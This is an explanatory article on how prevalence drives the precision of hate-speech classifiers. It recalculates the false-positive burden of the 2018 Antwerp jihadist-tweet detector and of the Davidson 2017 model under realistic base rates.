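# Precision and recall in automated hate-speech moderation: why high-recall classifiers flag innocent users

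## What precision, recall and the false positive rate measure

Hate speech attacks people for a group characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Most large social media platforms forbid it, but none has enough staff to read every post, so they use classifiers to do much of the searching. These programs score each post for how likely it is to be hate speech. The platform then deletes high-scoring posts, hides them, or sends them to a human moderator. Researchers and some public authorities also use classifiers to find or count hateful posts.

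A hate-speech classifier can miss hate speech, or it can flag an innocent user whose post breaks no rule. Making the classifier more sensitive reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. The size of these changes depends heavily on how rare hate speech is, and ignoring that rarity is a common mistake called the base rate fallacy.

### From a score to a flag

Most hate-speech classifiers learn from examples. People label thousands of posts as hateful or not, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups as well as it can. The classifier then gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1. Google's widely used Perspective API, described in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, returns a separate score for each of several attributes, including insult, threat and identity attack.

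A platform uses a classifier's score by choosing a threshold and flagging every post that scores above it. In Stanford's *Precision and Recall Exercise*, students receive a list of posts about the Igbo, an ethnic group in Nigeria, and choose the score at which their imaginary platform starts deleting. At a threshold of 0.12, the platform deletes eight of the posts. A higher threshold would spare some of those eight, but not necessarily the harmless ones.

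### Four outcomes and three rates

Take an invented platform with a million posts, of which 1% are hateful. Its classifier flags 90% of the hateful posts and 5% of the harmless ones. Every post then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 9,000 (true positives) | 1,000 (false negatives) | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 (false positives) | 940,500 (true negatives) | 990,000 |
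| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of hate speech that the classifier flags, here 9,000 out of 10,000 posts, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 49,500 out of 990,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hate speech, here 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%. *Hate Speech Detection* (Zhang and Luo, 2018) lists precision, recall and F1, which combines the two, as the field's customary measures, but does not include the false positive rate.

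The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that get flagged, is easily confused with one minus precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmless. In the example, the same 49,500 posts are 5% of all harmless posts and about 85% of all flagged posts. A user who writes twenty harmless posts can expect one flag on average, but about seventeen of every twenty flagged posts that a moderator opens will be harmless.

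Prevalence is the share of posts that are hate speech, which is 1% in the example. Some platforms count views instead. Pinterest measures the fraction of a day's views that went to content that violates a given policy, so a hateful post counts in proportion to its views (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

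Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged posts, but to estimate recall they must also search the posts that the classifier didn't flag, where hate speech is scarcest. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) estimated recall for the social network Bluesky from a random sample of 1,000 posts. It found 27 unsafe posts, counting all kinds of harm and not only hate speech. Bluesky's own moderation had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 22%. Because the estimate rests on only 27 posts, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 41%.

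### Why precision depends on prevalence

Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. Hateful posts make up a share $\pi$ of everything, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of them, so correct flags amount to $r\pi$ of all posts. Harmless posts make up the remaining $1-\pi$, and the classifier flags a share $f$ of those, so false flags amount to $f(1-\pi)$. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

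$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the second term of the denominator is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, so precision is 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15.4%.

The ratio of correct flags to false ones is $(r/f) \times \pi/(1-\pi)$. The first factor, 18 in the example, describes the classifier, and the second, 1/99, describes the platform. Together they give 2 correct flags for every 11 false ones. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation and explains why the two factors are separate. Recall is calculated from hateful posts only and the false positive rate from harmless posts only, so a change in the mix of posts changes neither. Precision is calculated from both groups, and it falls towards zero as hate speech gets rarer, provided the classifier makes any false positives.

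In a test on a million posts, half of them hateful, the same classifier flags 450,000 hateful posts and 25,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 95%.

Test sets really are rich in hate speech, for an understandable reason: at 1% prevalence a labeller reads a hundred random posts to find one hateful example. So researchers go looking where they expect to find some. The seven Twitter datasets that Zhang and Luo compiled all came from searches by keyword or hashtag, and hateful tweets made up between 5.8% and 31.6% of each. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, who built a dataset of sexist comments in Arabic, had a language model screen 77,603 YouTube comments first. It marked 16.8% of them as sexist, and the two researchers drew from that pile so heavily that it supplied 41.9% of their sample. On a live platform the share is far lower; Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues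 (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, put it at 0.29% of tweets. The invented classifier, with recall still at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, would do as follows at each of these levels:

| Setting | Prevalence | Precision | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hateful test set | 50% | 95% | 0.06 |
| Richest dataset in Zhang and Luo | 31.6% | 89% | 0.12 |
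| Poorest dataset in Zhang and Luo | 5.8% | 53% | 0.9 |
| Invented platform | 1% | 15% | 5.5 |
| Twitter, as estimated by Tonneau and colleagues | 0.29% | 5% | 19 |

The formula is simple, but it can rarely be checked against real data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tests it with a detector that identifies economic announcements from jumps in the price of stock-index futures. Official records show which detections were correct. Across three sets of time windows, precision was 100% when every window contained an announcement, 91% when 82% did, and 18% when about 10% did. For the third set, the formula predicted 17.7%, while averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%.

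To get that result, Huang and colleagues entered into the formula the recall they had measured in each set, because recall can change from one set to another. It stays the same only if the hateful posts in the new setting resemble those in the test set. Likewise, the false positive rate stays the same only if the harmless posts are similar. A forum full of coarse but permitted banter will produce more false positives than a recipe forum, even at the same prevalence and threshold.

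Precision on a test set rich in hate speech also barely reflects differences in the false positive rate, the number that matters most on a platform. A rival classifier with the same recall of 90% but a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 99% on the half-hateful test, close to the first classifier's 95%. On the invented platform, the rival's precision would be 48%, three times the first classifier's.

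Williams notes that the mix of examples in training also shifts a classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier was trained on data that were half hateful, where a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance that a post was hateful. On a platform with 1% prevalence, the same score would mean a chance of about 8%, because the odds of 9 to 1 shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore be much less strict there than it sounds.

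### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose the hypothetical platform, under pressure to catch more hateful posts, lowers its threshold, which raises recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 10%. The classifier now flags 9,500 hateful posts and 99,000 harmless ones, and precision falls from 15% to about 9%.

The lower threshold looks worse when the flags it adds are considered separately. Of these 50,000 flags, 500 are correct. That is 1%, the same as the prevalence, so the platform would have done as well by choosing the extra posts at random. Real classifiers may do somewhat better at that point, but the posts just below a sensible threshold are generally the hardest to classify, and on a platform nearly all of them are harmless.

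At 90% recall, half the flags would be correct only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.9%. This classifier's rate at that recall is 5%, so the platform would need either a better classifier or a higher threshold that misses more hate speech. The harm from false flags also depends on what a flag does. The Stanford exercise has students set a second threshold for a milder step, showing the "report" button more prominently, where a mistake takes up some of a moderator's time but barely affects the author.

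### Scores that sum up a test

Published results usually combine precision and recall into one figure, the F1 score. It is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is closer to the lower of the two. The invented classifier has an F1 of 0.92 on the test set where half the posts are hateful, and 0.26 on the platform. The score also ignores the harmless posts that the classifier correctly left alone, which creates a separate problem.

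F1 is calculated at one threshold, while average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The scikit-learn programming library's documentation page *sklearn.metrics.average_precision_score* gives the formula as $\sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})P_n$. Moving from the strictest threshold to the most lax, it multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds the results. In the example, the step from 90% to 95% recall adds 0.05 × 0.088, or about 0.004, out of a possible 0.05. Random scores would give an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, so 0.3 is about what chance would give on a dataset that is 30% hateful, but it is respectable on a live platform, where hate speech is much rarer.

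Cross-validation is a method for testing a classifier on posts it wasn't trained on. The researcher splits a dataset into, say, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. But every part has the same prevalence of hate speech as the full dataset, so the measured precision is specific to that prevalence.

### Who decides which posts are harmless

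A false positive is a flagged post that breaks no rule, so the number of false positives depends on which rules apply, a complication the arithmetic so far has ignored. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects 20 definitions from platforms, official documents, datasets and other sources, and breaks them down into 14 components. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) compare criteria that include one based on a text's wording and another based on its author's intention. A post that quotes a string of severe slurs in order to condemn them violates the first but not the second, so the same flag is correct under one and a false positive under the other. An off-the-shelf classifier has its makers' definition built in. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, therefore wants researchers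 to check such a classifier on the language of the platform they are studying before they trust its counts (*Evaluation in Online Safety*).

People who agree on a rule can still apply it differently. Tonneau and colleagues gave trained native speakers a codebook that followed Twitter's own policy and had three of them label each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral. Their agreement was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

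Much of the disagreement between labellers is about whether a post is hate speech or only offensive, which determines whether a flag counts as correct or false. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts with three labellers each. The labellers split on 48.7% of the posts in its training portion. In the test portion, 42.6% of the splits were purely between "hate speech" and "offensive". Carelessness could explain some of that disagreement, but three labellers per post are too few to show how much. The labellers also marked the words that led to their verdicts, and in these borderline cases people who disagreed had often marked much the same words, sometimes exactly the same ones. They seem to have read the posts similarly but applied different thresholds for hate speech.

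Labels also depend on who the labellers are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Labellers also often see less context than the users did. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, some of the apparent false positives were replies that labellers had to judge without seeing the post that prompted them.

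Datasets usually hide these splits by recording only the majority vote. If two labellers out of three call a comment sexist, the dataset records it as sexist, and, as Bazaid and Zubiaga observe, a model that matches the third labeller is counted as wrong. The classifiers that Muhumuza and colleagues trained were right on about 80% of the posts on which labellers agreed and on 55 to 58% of the rest. Part of that drop may come from the labels themselves. If two-thirds of all potential labellers would call a post hateful, a random panel of three will return a majority for "hateful" only 74% of the time. A classifier that flags every post of this kind will therefore be marked as producing a false positive on about a quarter of them, however good it is.

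Measured recall also depends on which sentences are labelled hateful. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming platform Twitch, tested Twitch's chat filter on a dataset that records how far labellers agreed that each sentence was offensive. The same filter's recall fell when the researchers also counted sentences with less agreement as hateful.

At a given false positive rate, the rarer violations are, the larger the share of reported violations that are false, and this applies to labellers as well as classifiers. Dobi and colleagues, who use a language model to label Pinterest's samples, calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable content, about half of the violations it reports are false. When Pinterest's specialists review such mistakes, they mostly find content close to the policy line and rarely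 anything plainly benign.

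## The Antwerp detector of jihadist tweets, 2018

In February 2018, three Belgian researchers described a program that finds jihadist hate speech on Twitter "with over 80% accuracy". *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen, 2018) also gives full counts of the program's errors. Although the technology is now dated, readers can still use those counts to recalculate its performance for a platform where such tweets are rare. De Smedt and De Pauw were language technologists at the University of Antwerp. Van Ostaeyen, at Leuven, was an expert on the Islamic State (ISIS), the armed group that was then using Twitter to recruit and to frighten people.

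The authors understood the trade-off. A system that flags every tweet, they wrote, finds all the hate speech "but also calls everyone a jihadist".

### What the detector learned from

To collect hateful examples, the researchers searched Twitter for words such as *kuffar* (unbelievers) and checked who used them. A username modelled on a fighter's nom de guerre or a picture of a masked gunman was a strong cue that a profile was jihadist, and the researchers read its tweets to confirm this. They found more profiles through each one's contacts. Software then downloaded the tweets of all 367 profiles, mainly in the aftermath of ten attacks. The resulting set of 49,311 tweets was called HATE.

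The opposite set, SAFE, held 35,166 tweets by 66 users who wrote about Islam, Iraq, Syria or Western culture without spreading hate. The users included reporters, imams, BBC Arabic and an account that parodied ISIS. The researchers then added 15,000 random tweets from 15,000 users, on topics from cooking to sports.

A tweet's label depended mostly on who had written it. The authors say they double-checked both sets extensively, but the sample of downloaded tweets they printed includes "No problem akhil fadil", a polite reply to another user. A program trained on such labels learns how jihadists and their fans write, which only partly overlaps with hate speech, so some flags counted as correct may be on tweets that attack nobody. *Studying Jihadists on Social Media*, a critique of how researchers in this field collect Twitter data, found that the usual methods were prone to sampling bias and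 that the resulting datasets were poorly filtered and validated.

The detector uses character trigrams, which are runs of three characters. It breaks *kuffar* into *kuf*, *uff*, *ffa* and *far*. The variant spelling *kufr* also contains *kuf*, so the program can connect the two words without a dictionary. Before training, the researchers replaced usernames and web addresses with placeholders and removed the hashtag symbol, to stop the program from memorizing particular accounts and links.

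Each tweet then becomes a list of trigram counts, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per trigram. A support vector machine, a standard learning method of the time, finds the boundary that best separates the HATE points from the SAFE ones, with as wide a margin as possible. The side of the boundary on which a new tweet falls determines its label. The researchers preferred this method to a deep neural network because it was easier to interpret and trained in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware, so they could retrain it as jihadist slang changed.

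A separate word count indicates which words the classifier could use as cues. Of the tweets containing *kuffar* or its variants, 98% came from the HATE set, as did 90% of those containing *umma*, the worldwide community of Muslims, and 88% of those containing *sharia*. The figure was above 95% for the Arabic for "in the name", as in "in the name of Allah the Merciful", an everyday religious formula. According to the paper, no single word needs to raise a red flag because the combination counts. That is fair, but a devout user with no sympathy for ISIS can easily combine several of these words in one tweet.

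### Recounting the errors

For the test, the authors took 45,000 tweets from each set and applied three-part cross-validation. They don't mention keeping each author's tweets together, so the program may have had help from writing styles it had already seen. Added together, the three error tables come to this:

| | Flagged as HATE | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HATE tweets | 37,748 | 7,252 | 45,000 |
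| SAFE tweets | 8,708 | 36,292 | 45,000 |

The report gives a recall of 82.26%, a precision of 82.30% and an F1 of 82%, all based on averages across two classes, HATE and SAFE. For HATE alone, recall is 83.9% (37,748 out of 45,000) and precision is 81.3% (37,748 out of 46,456). For SAFE, recall is 80.6% and precision is 83.3%.

The averaging changes little here, but it leaves out the false positive rate, which was 19.4%. The program flagged 8,708 of the 45,000 tweets that the researchers had chosen as harmless.

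In a balanced test, the false positive rate (19.4%) and the share of flags that are wrong (18.7%) are nearly equal, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. The paper describes precision as how many hateful tweets the system can expose "without falsely accusing anyone", which makes 81% sound tolerable.

### Thousands of harmless tweets for every hateful one

Directly after reporting their results, the researchers described the test as "lab conditions", because half the tweets were hateful and a random guess would be right half the time. They expected "thousands of SAFE tweets for every HATE tweet" in real life, which would make the problem "much harder", but they didn't calculate by how much.

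At 1,000 harmless tweets to each hateful one, the low end of what they expected, the program flags on average 193.5 harmless tweets for every 0.839 hateful ones. It scored 81% in the laboratory, but at this ratio its precision is 0.839 / 194.3, or about 0.4%, which means roughly 230 false flags for every correct one.

An outside estimate suggests that the ratio was about right. In *The ISIS Twitter Census*, Berger and Morgan (2015) estimated that ISIS supporters used at least 46,000 accounts in late 2014 and found that a typical one tweeted 7.3 times a day, which makes about 336,000 tweets a day. Twitter was then reporting 500 million tweets a day, or about 1,500 for each one by an ISIS supporter. The true ratio for hate speech could well be higher, because the 46,000 accounts weren't all active at once and much of what they posted was prayers or news. It could also be lower, because Berger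 and Morgan's maximum of 90,000 accounts would roughly halve it and they didn't count supporters of rival groups such as Al-Qaeda.

With 1,500 other tweets for every tweet by an ISIS supporter, precision would be about 0.3%. If the program had run on a full day of Twitter in 2014, it would have flagged about 280,000 tweets by ISIS supporters and 97 million by everyone else.

The figure of 97 million may be too high because it assumes that the program makes errors as often on Twitter as a whole as it did on the SAFE set. Most of that set was about Islam and the Middle East, where harmless tweets share a lot of vocabulary with jihadist ones. A random tweet about football should be easier to recognize as safe. The report doesn't give separate error counts for the 15,000 random tweets. If the program wrongly flagged none of them, and the test drew evenly on the whole SAFE set, then it must have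 flagged about 28% of the tweets by the reporters, imams and other users. The total on Twitter would then be much smaller, but the errors would fall mostly on people who write about Syria or their religion.

If there were 1,000 harmless tweets for every jihadist one and recall stayed the same, the program could wrongly flag only about one harmless tweet in 10,700 for nine in ten flags to be correct. It flagged one in five, about 2,000 times that rate, and a slightly better algorithm wouldn't close the gap. The Antwerp researchers mention a rival system with 98% accuracy in its own test, but suspect that it had memorized the hashtags of the two months its data covered. Even if that system did have 98% recall and a false positive rate of 2%, its precision at 1,000 to 1 would be under 5%.

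A stricter threshold might get closer, but it would miss more hateful tweets. The original paper reports results at only one setting, though a follow-up gives a hint of how a stricter one would perform. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the word *kuffar* appeared in about 3% of HATE tweets and 0.05% of SAFE ones. With 1,000 safe tweets for every hateful one, a rule that flagged only this word would have a precision of almost 6%, more than ten times that of the full detector, but would miss 97% of the hateful tweets. Even these figures overstate the rule's performance, because the researchers had used the same word to find the jihadist profiles.

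The study also had far too few harmless tweets to confirm a false-positive rate of one in 10,700. At that rate, a test with 45,000 harmless tweets would produce about four false positives, too few to tell a program that meets the target from one that misses it by a factor of two.

Two weeks before the Antwerp report came out, the British government claimed an even lower false positive rate for a new tool that detects ISIS propaganda videos. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the tool detected 94% of these videos, and of a million randomly selected videos "only 50 would require additional human review", or one in 20,000. If there were 1,000 harmless videos for each ISIS one, precision would be about 95%.

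The task was narrower. The developers told Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* that they had concentrated on a "canon" of official and semi-official ISIS productions, which are presumably much more alike than the tweets of 367 people in a dozen languages. Channel 4 also got the government to correct its claim about the 50 videos. Those were only the false flags, and a reviewer would have to watch the correct ones too to tell them apart. If a million videos included 100 from ISIS, the tool would flag about 144, and 94 of those flags (65%) would be correct. The figure of 50 was also based on random videos, and when asked whether the tool made more mistakes on footage of the Syrian war, the developer said he didn't know.

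Readers need the rate measured on random material to estimate how many false flags to expect overall, and the rate measured on material that resembles jihadist tweets to estimate how often a war reporter or an imam will be wrongly flagged.

### Manifestos, encyclopedia articles and Alice

The researchers also tested their program on texts from outside their own collection and concluded that its performance was "relatively stable across domains". The accuracy figures are close, at 86%, 86% and 80%, but they measure different things.

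Only one of the three tests had a large number of harmless texts. It mixed 50 jihadist manifestos, each a few thousand words long, with 450 random Wikipedia articles in the same languages. The program flagged 40 of the manifestos and 60 of the articles. It classified 430 of the 500 texts correctly, an accuracy of 86%, while a program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 90%. Of the detector's 100 flags, 40 were correct, a precision of 40%.

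The test used nine harmless texts for each manifesto, a far lower ratio than Twitter's. If the ratio were 1,000 to 1 and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 0.6%.

The second test used about 17,000 tweets by more than 100 pro-ISIS users, from a public dataset on the data-science site Kaggle. The program flagged 76% of the tweets. The researchers say it also correctly left alone another 10% or so, which were fairly neutral news updates, and they added the two shares to get 86%. If so, the program flagged none of roughly 1,700 tweets of war news. At the false positive rate of the main test, it would have flagged about 330 of them. The researchers give no count that would explain the difference.

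The third test used 5,000 messages from jihadist channels on Telegram, a messaging app, and the program's accuracy was 80%. Accuracy is the same as recall here, because the test counted every message as jihadist and so no false positives were possible. The system that "calls everyone a jihadist" would have scored 100% on Telegram and about 90% on Kaggle, beating the real detector both times. Only a handful of the Kaggle authors were in the program's training data, so these tests are useful evidence that it recognizes jihadist writing by new people, but they provide almost no evidence about how it treats innocent users.

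The program cleared 93% of the last text, *Alice in Wonderland*, which gives another false positive rate, 7%, for prose unrelated to jihad. The table shows what each measured rate would mean at a ratio of 1,000 to 1, with recall kept at 83.9%, along with the rates that a platform would need.

| Harmless material | False positive rate | Precision at 1,000 to 1 | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
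| SAFE tweets | 19.4% | 0.4% | 231 |
| Wikipedia articles | 13.3% | 0.6% | 159 |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | 7% | 1.2% | 83 |
| Needed for 50% precision | 0.084% | 50% | 1 |
| Needed for 90% precision | 0.0093% | 90% | 0.11 |

Whichever of the measured rates is closest to the truth for ordinary tweets, about 99 flags in 100 would be wrong.

### Sorting for a reader and accusing a person

A detector this imprecise can still be useful if a flag means only that someone should take a look. In all three of its intended uses, a person reads what it flags.

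The first was a dashboard for a platform's moderators, who would inspect only the flagged tweets. At 1,000 to 1, the program would flag about a fifth of all tweets, including 84% of the hateful ones. That would spare moderators most of the tweets, but at five seconds each, one day's 97 million flags would still keep about 17,000 moderators busy for an eight-hour shift. Even at the *Alice* rate, it would take 6,000. The dashboard makes more sense after another filter. If users' reports had already produced a pile in which one tweet in ten was hateful, about a third of the program's flags would be correct. This assumes that its error rates would hold up on that pile, where the harmless tweets would probably be harder to classify.

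Their second proposal was for police, who could run the program from a USB stick on a confiscated hard drive to see which documents to inspect first. If a drive held 10,000 documents, 100 of them manifestos, and the program had the same error rates as in the Wikipedia test, it would flag 1,400 documents, 80 of them manifestos. An investigator who read 1,400 documents at random would find about 14. Only 6% of the flags would be correct, but the program would still save the investigator a great deal of time. If the investigator eventually read the rest as well, they would find the 20 missed manifestos, and the errors would only have wasted time.

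On a drive with no manifestos, the program flags about 1,330 documents. Using those flags to decide what to read first is harmless, if useless. But an officer who reported that software had found more than a thousand suspected jihadist texts on the device would cast suspicion on an innocent person. The program has the same error rate in both cases, and the difference is whether somebody reads the documents before drawing a conclusion about their owner.

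McLoughlin, quoted about the Home Office tool in Verdict's *The AI tool being used to eliminate Islamic State propaganda*, makes a similar point that a miss lets something dangerous through, while a false flag gives a human reviewer extra work. But a false flag only means extra work if there is a reviewer who has time to check it and is free to disagree with it.

The third use was research, which includes finding new slang and counting hateful tweets. A scholar looking for slang can tolerate many irrelevant results, because one good example is enough. False positives are a bigger problem for counting. With 1,000 harmless tweets for every hateful one, the program would flag 19.42% of all tweets, although only 0.1% are hateful. If the amount of hate speech then doubled, the flagged share would rise only to 19.48%. Any small shift in what harmless users talk about could hide that change. Researchers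 who count rare extremist texts today also have to consider false negatives. *Beyond the pale* (2026), which measures extremist speech in the training data of large language models, warns that its method probably misses some, because documents rejected at the first stage are hard to recheck.

The researchers' trial of the program came closer to accusing a particular user. In February 2018 they followed *Inside News*, a Twitter account that presented itself as a neutral news agency and had over 90,000 followers. The program flagged 70% of its roughly 700 tweets. The researchers read them and found sporadic references to "the apostates", a link to an ISIS newsletter and a pro-ISIS slant. Twitter suspended the account at the end of the month. The researchers were probably right about *Inside News*. Hundreds of tweets together give much stronger evidence than a single flag, and 70% is well above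 the 19.4% of harmless tweets that the program flagged on average.

But an account that posts only about the war should be compared with each of the 66 SAFE users, particularly the reporters, rather than with that average, and the paper doesn't report the flagged share for each user. According to the paper, most of the account's tweets were not blatant hate speech, so at least 140 of the roughly 490 flags fell on tweets that weren't. Reading the tweets, rather than counting flags, settled the matter. The researchers had also identified 8,000 of the account's followers before it was suspended, and following an account that looks like a news agency is weak evidence against a user.

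The report says little about such risks. Its firmest warning is about a different technique, a map of who cites whom among accounts connected to an ISIS magazine. It calls manual review "always necessary" there because jihadists also cite journalists and experts. One of the false positives was @p_vanostaeyen, the account of one of the report's co-authors. The report gives no such warning for the text classifier, and it ends with an offer to share the data freely with "known intelligence agencies" and research institutes.

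De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues were franker in their follow-up that September. They called such systems problematic "in the wild" because of their high error rate, and explained that 80% accuracy can mean that two in ten SAFE messages get the label HATE. They also reported a much worse result for racist comments in Dutch, with 39% precision and 70% recall. They recommended that any system put into use include tools that show moderators which words led to a flag. They also doubted whether automated measures against hate speech were legal, "despite all good intentions".

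Textgain, the company De Smedt and De Pauw had co-founded, continued the work. In 2024 it was one of four winners of a European competition, with a plan for a language model to detect hate speech in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Next Web's *Belgian startup to build LLM that detects hate speech* (2024). De Pauw told The Brussels Times, in *The Belgian company building the world's first AI model*, that Textgain would not release the model openly, for fear that "bad actors" would use it to write hate speech at scale.

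## How an F1 score hides wrongly flagged posts

The Antwerp researchers averaged their figures over two classes, which did little harm because the classes were equally large. When one class is small, the average can be high even if most of the flags are wrong. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) reported a classifier with an overall precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.90. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61. Anyone who reads the full paragraph in the paper sees both sets of figures, but the overall set is the one that fits in an abstract or a comparison table.

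### Three labels instead of two

Davidson and colleagues wanted to stop classifiers from confusing hate speech with swearing. They cite an earlier study which found that 86% of tweets labelled as racist were given that label because they contained offensive words. So they gave their labellers three options: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

The researchers began with a list of terms from Hatebase.org, a website where users record words they consider hateful. They searched Twitter for these terms, found 33,458 users, and collected 85.4 million tweets from those users' timelines. From these they drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, and the researchers used the majority label. They had told the workers that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of functional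 tests for hate-speech classifiers, reports that the published file contains 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that were neither. A program that flagged every tweet with a listed word would therefore have had a precision of about 6% on this sample.

The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a tweet and converts the sum into a probability. Its features include short word sequences, parts of speech, readability and sentiment. Davidson and colleagues trained one model for each label and gave every tweet the label with the highest probability.

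### Which way the errors ran

The paper shows the errors as a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones, in shares of each true class. Sadri (2024), in *Addressing Bias and Improving Transparency in Automated Hate Speech Detection Systems*, puts most of it into words. The model labelled 61% of hateful tweets correctly, 91% of offensive ones and 95% of the rest, and it called 31% of the hateful tweets offensive. When Sadri re-ran the code, these three rates of correct labels came out within a point of the originals. Davidson and colleagues add that about 5% of offensive and 2% of innocuous tweets were wrongly called hateful. Multiplying by the class sizes, and filling the remaining cells by subtraction, gives approximate counts:

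| Labellers' verdict | Model: hate | Model: offensive | Model: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 872 | 443 | 115 | 1,430 |
| Offensive | 960 | 17,463 | 767 | 19,190 |
| Neither | 83 | 125 | 3,955 | 4,163 |

Because the published shares are rounded, the counts in the offensive row could be off by about 100.

The model tested by Davidson and colleagues wrongly flagged about 1,040 tweets as hate speech, nearly twice as many as the 560 or so hateful tweets it missed. About 960 of those it wrongly flagged were offensive but not hateful, which is more than the 872 hateful tweets it found. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the model tended to rate tweets as less hateful or offensive than people had. That is right as a share of each class, because the model missed 39% of the hateful tweets and wrongly called only 5% of the 19,190 offensive ones hateful. Across all three labels,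 ratings that were too lenient also outnumber those that were too severe, by about 1,330 to 1,170, but only because the model labelled so many offensive tweets as harmless, and the gap is small enough that rounding could reverse it.

The published precision and recall alone lead to the same conclusion. A classifier whose recall is higher than its precision always flags more posts than there are hateful ones. The ratio of flagged to hateful posts is recall divided by precision, here 0.61/0.44, or about 1.4. Using this model to count hateful posts in the sample would overestimate their number by more than a third.

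Many of the wrongly flagged tweets contained several slurs used casually, and some quoted rap lyrics. One innocuous tweet that the model classified as hateful or offensive was by a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role. Some of the model's misses may have been labelling mistakes. One tweet labelled hateful used an obscenity about curiosity, and the researchers suspect that a labeller mistook curiosity for a person.

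The figures for new tweets are probably worse. According to the paper, the researchers trained the final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label those same tweets. If the published scores come from that run, they only show how well the model labels tweets it was trained on. Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024), in *HierSentNet*, trained a similar logistic regression on the same data and tested it on tweets held out from training, over five random splits. Precision on hate speech was 41% and recall was 49%. The features differed somewhat, so the comparison is loose.

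### Three ways to average

A weighted average counts each class in proportion to its size. A macro average counts all classes equally. For a micro average, one first pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of every class and then calculates a single score. From the reconstructed counts, they come to:

| | Share of tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
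| Offensive | 77.4% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Neither | 16.8% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Weighted average | | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Macro average | | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Micro average | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The weighted row matches the published overall figures, so Davidson and colleagues evidently used the weighted average. Hate speech carries 5.8% of the weight in that average, and the score mostly measures how well the model recognizes offensive tweets. The micro average has the same weakness. Each wrong label is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, the share of tweets labelled correctly.

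Changing every "hate" verdict from this model to "offensive" would leave it unable to detect any hate speech. It would lose 872 correct labels but gain 960, so its accuracy, which is also its weighted recall, would rise from 89.9% to 90.3%. Its weighted F1 would drop only from 0.90 to 0.88.

Zhang and Luo found in 2018 that most studies of hate-speech detection reported micro averages and that very few gave results for each class. In one of the exceptions, the F1 for sexist messages was 47 points below the micro F1 for the whole dataset. In Zhang and Luo's own experiments on Davidson's tweets, with the offensive and innocuous ones merged into "non-hate", their best network had a micro F1 of 0.94 but an F1 of 0.30 on hate speech. A program that flagged nothing would also have had a micro F1 of 0.94, because 94.2% of the tweets were non-hate.

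Progress is just as hard to see in a micro average. On a dataset where about 1% of the tweets were racist, the same network raised the F1 for racism from 0.41 to 0.54, but micro F1 rose only from 0.92 to 0.93. Zhang and Luo still used micro F1 to compare their results with earlier work, because that was what others had published. In their table, they present their 0.94 as an improvement on Davidson's 0.90, although one score is for two classes and the other for three. For hate speech alone, Davidson's published figures give an F1 of 0.51, well above 0.30, but that comparison is not fair either because the tests were too different.

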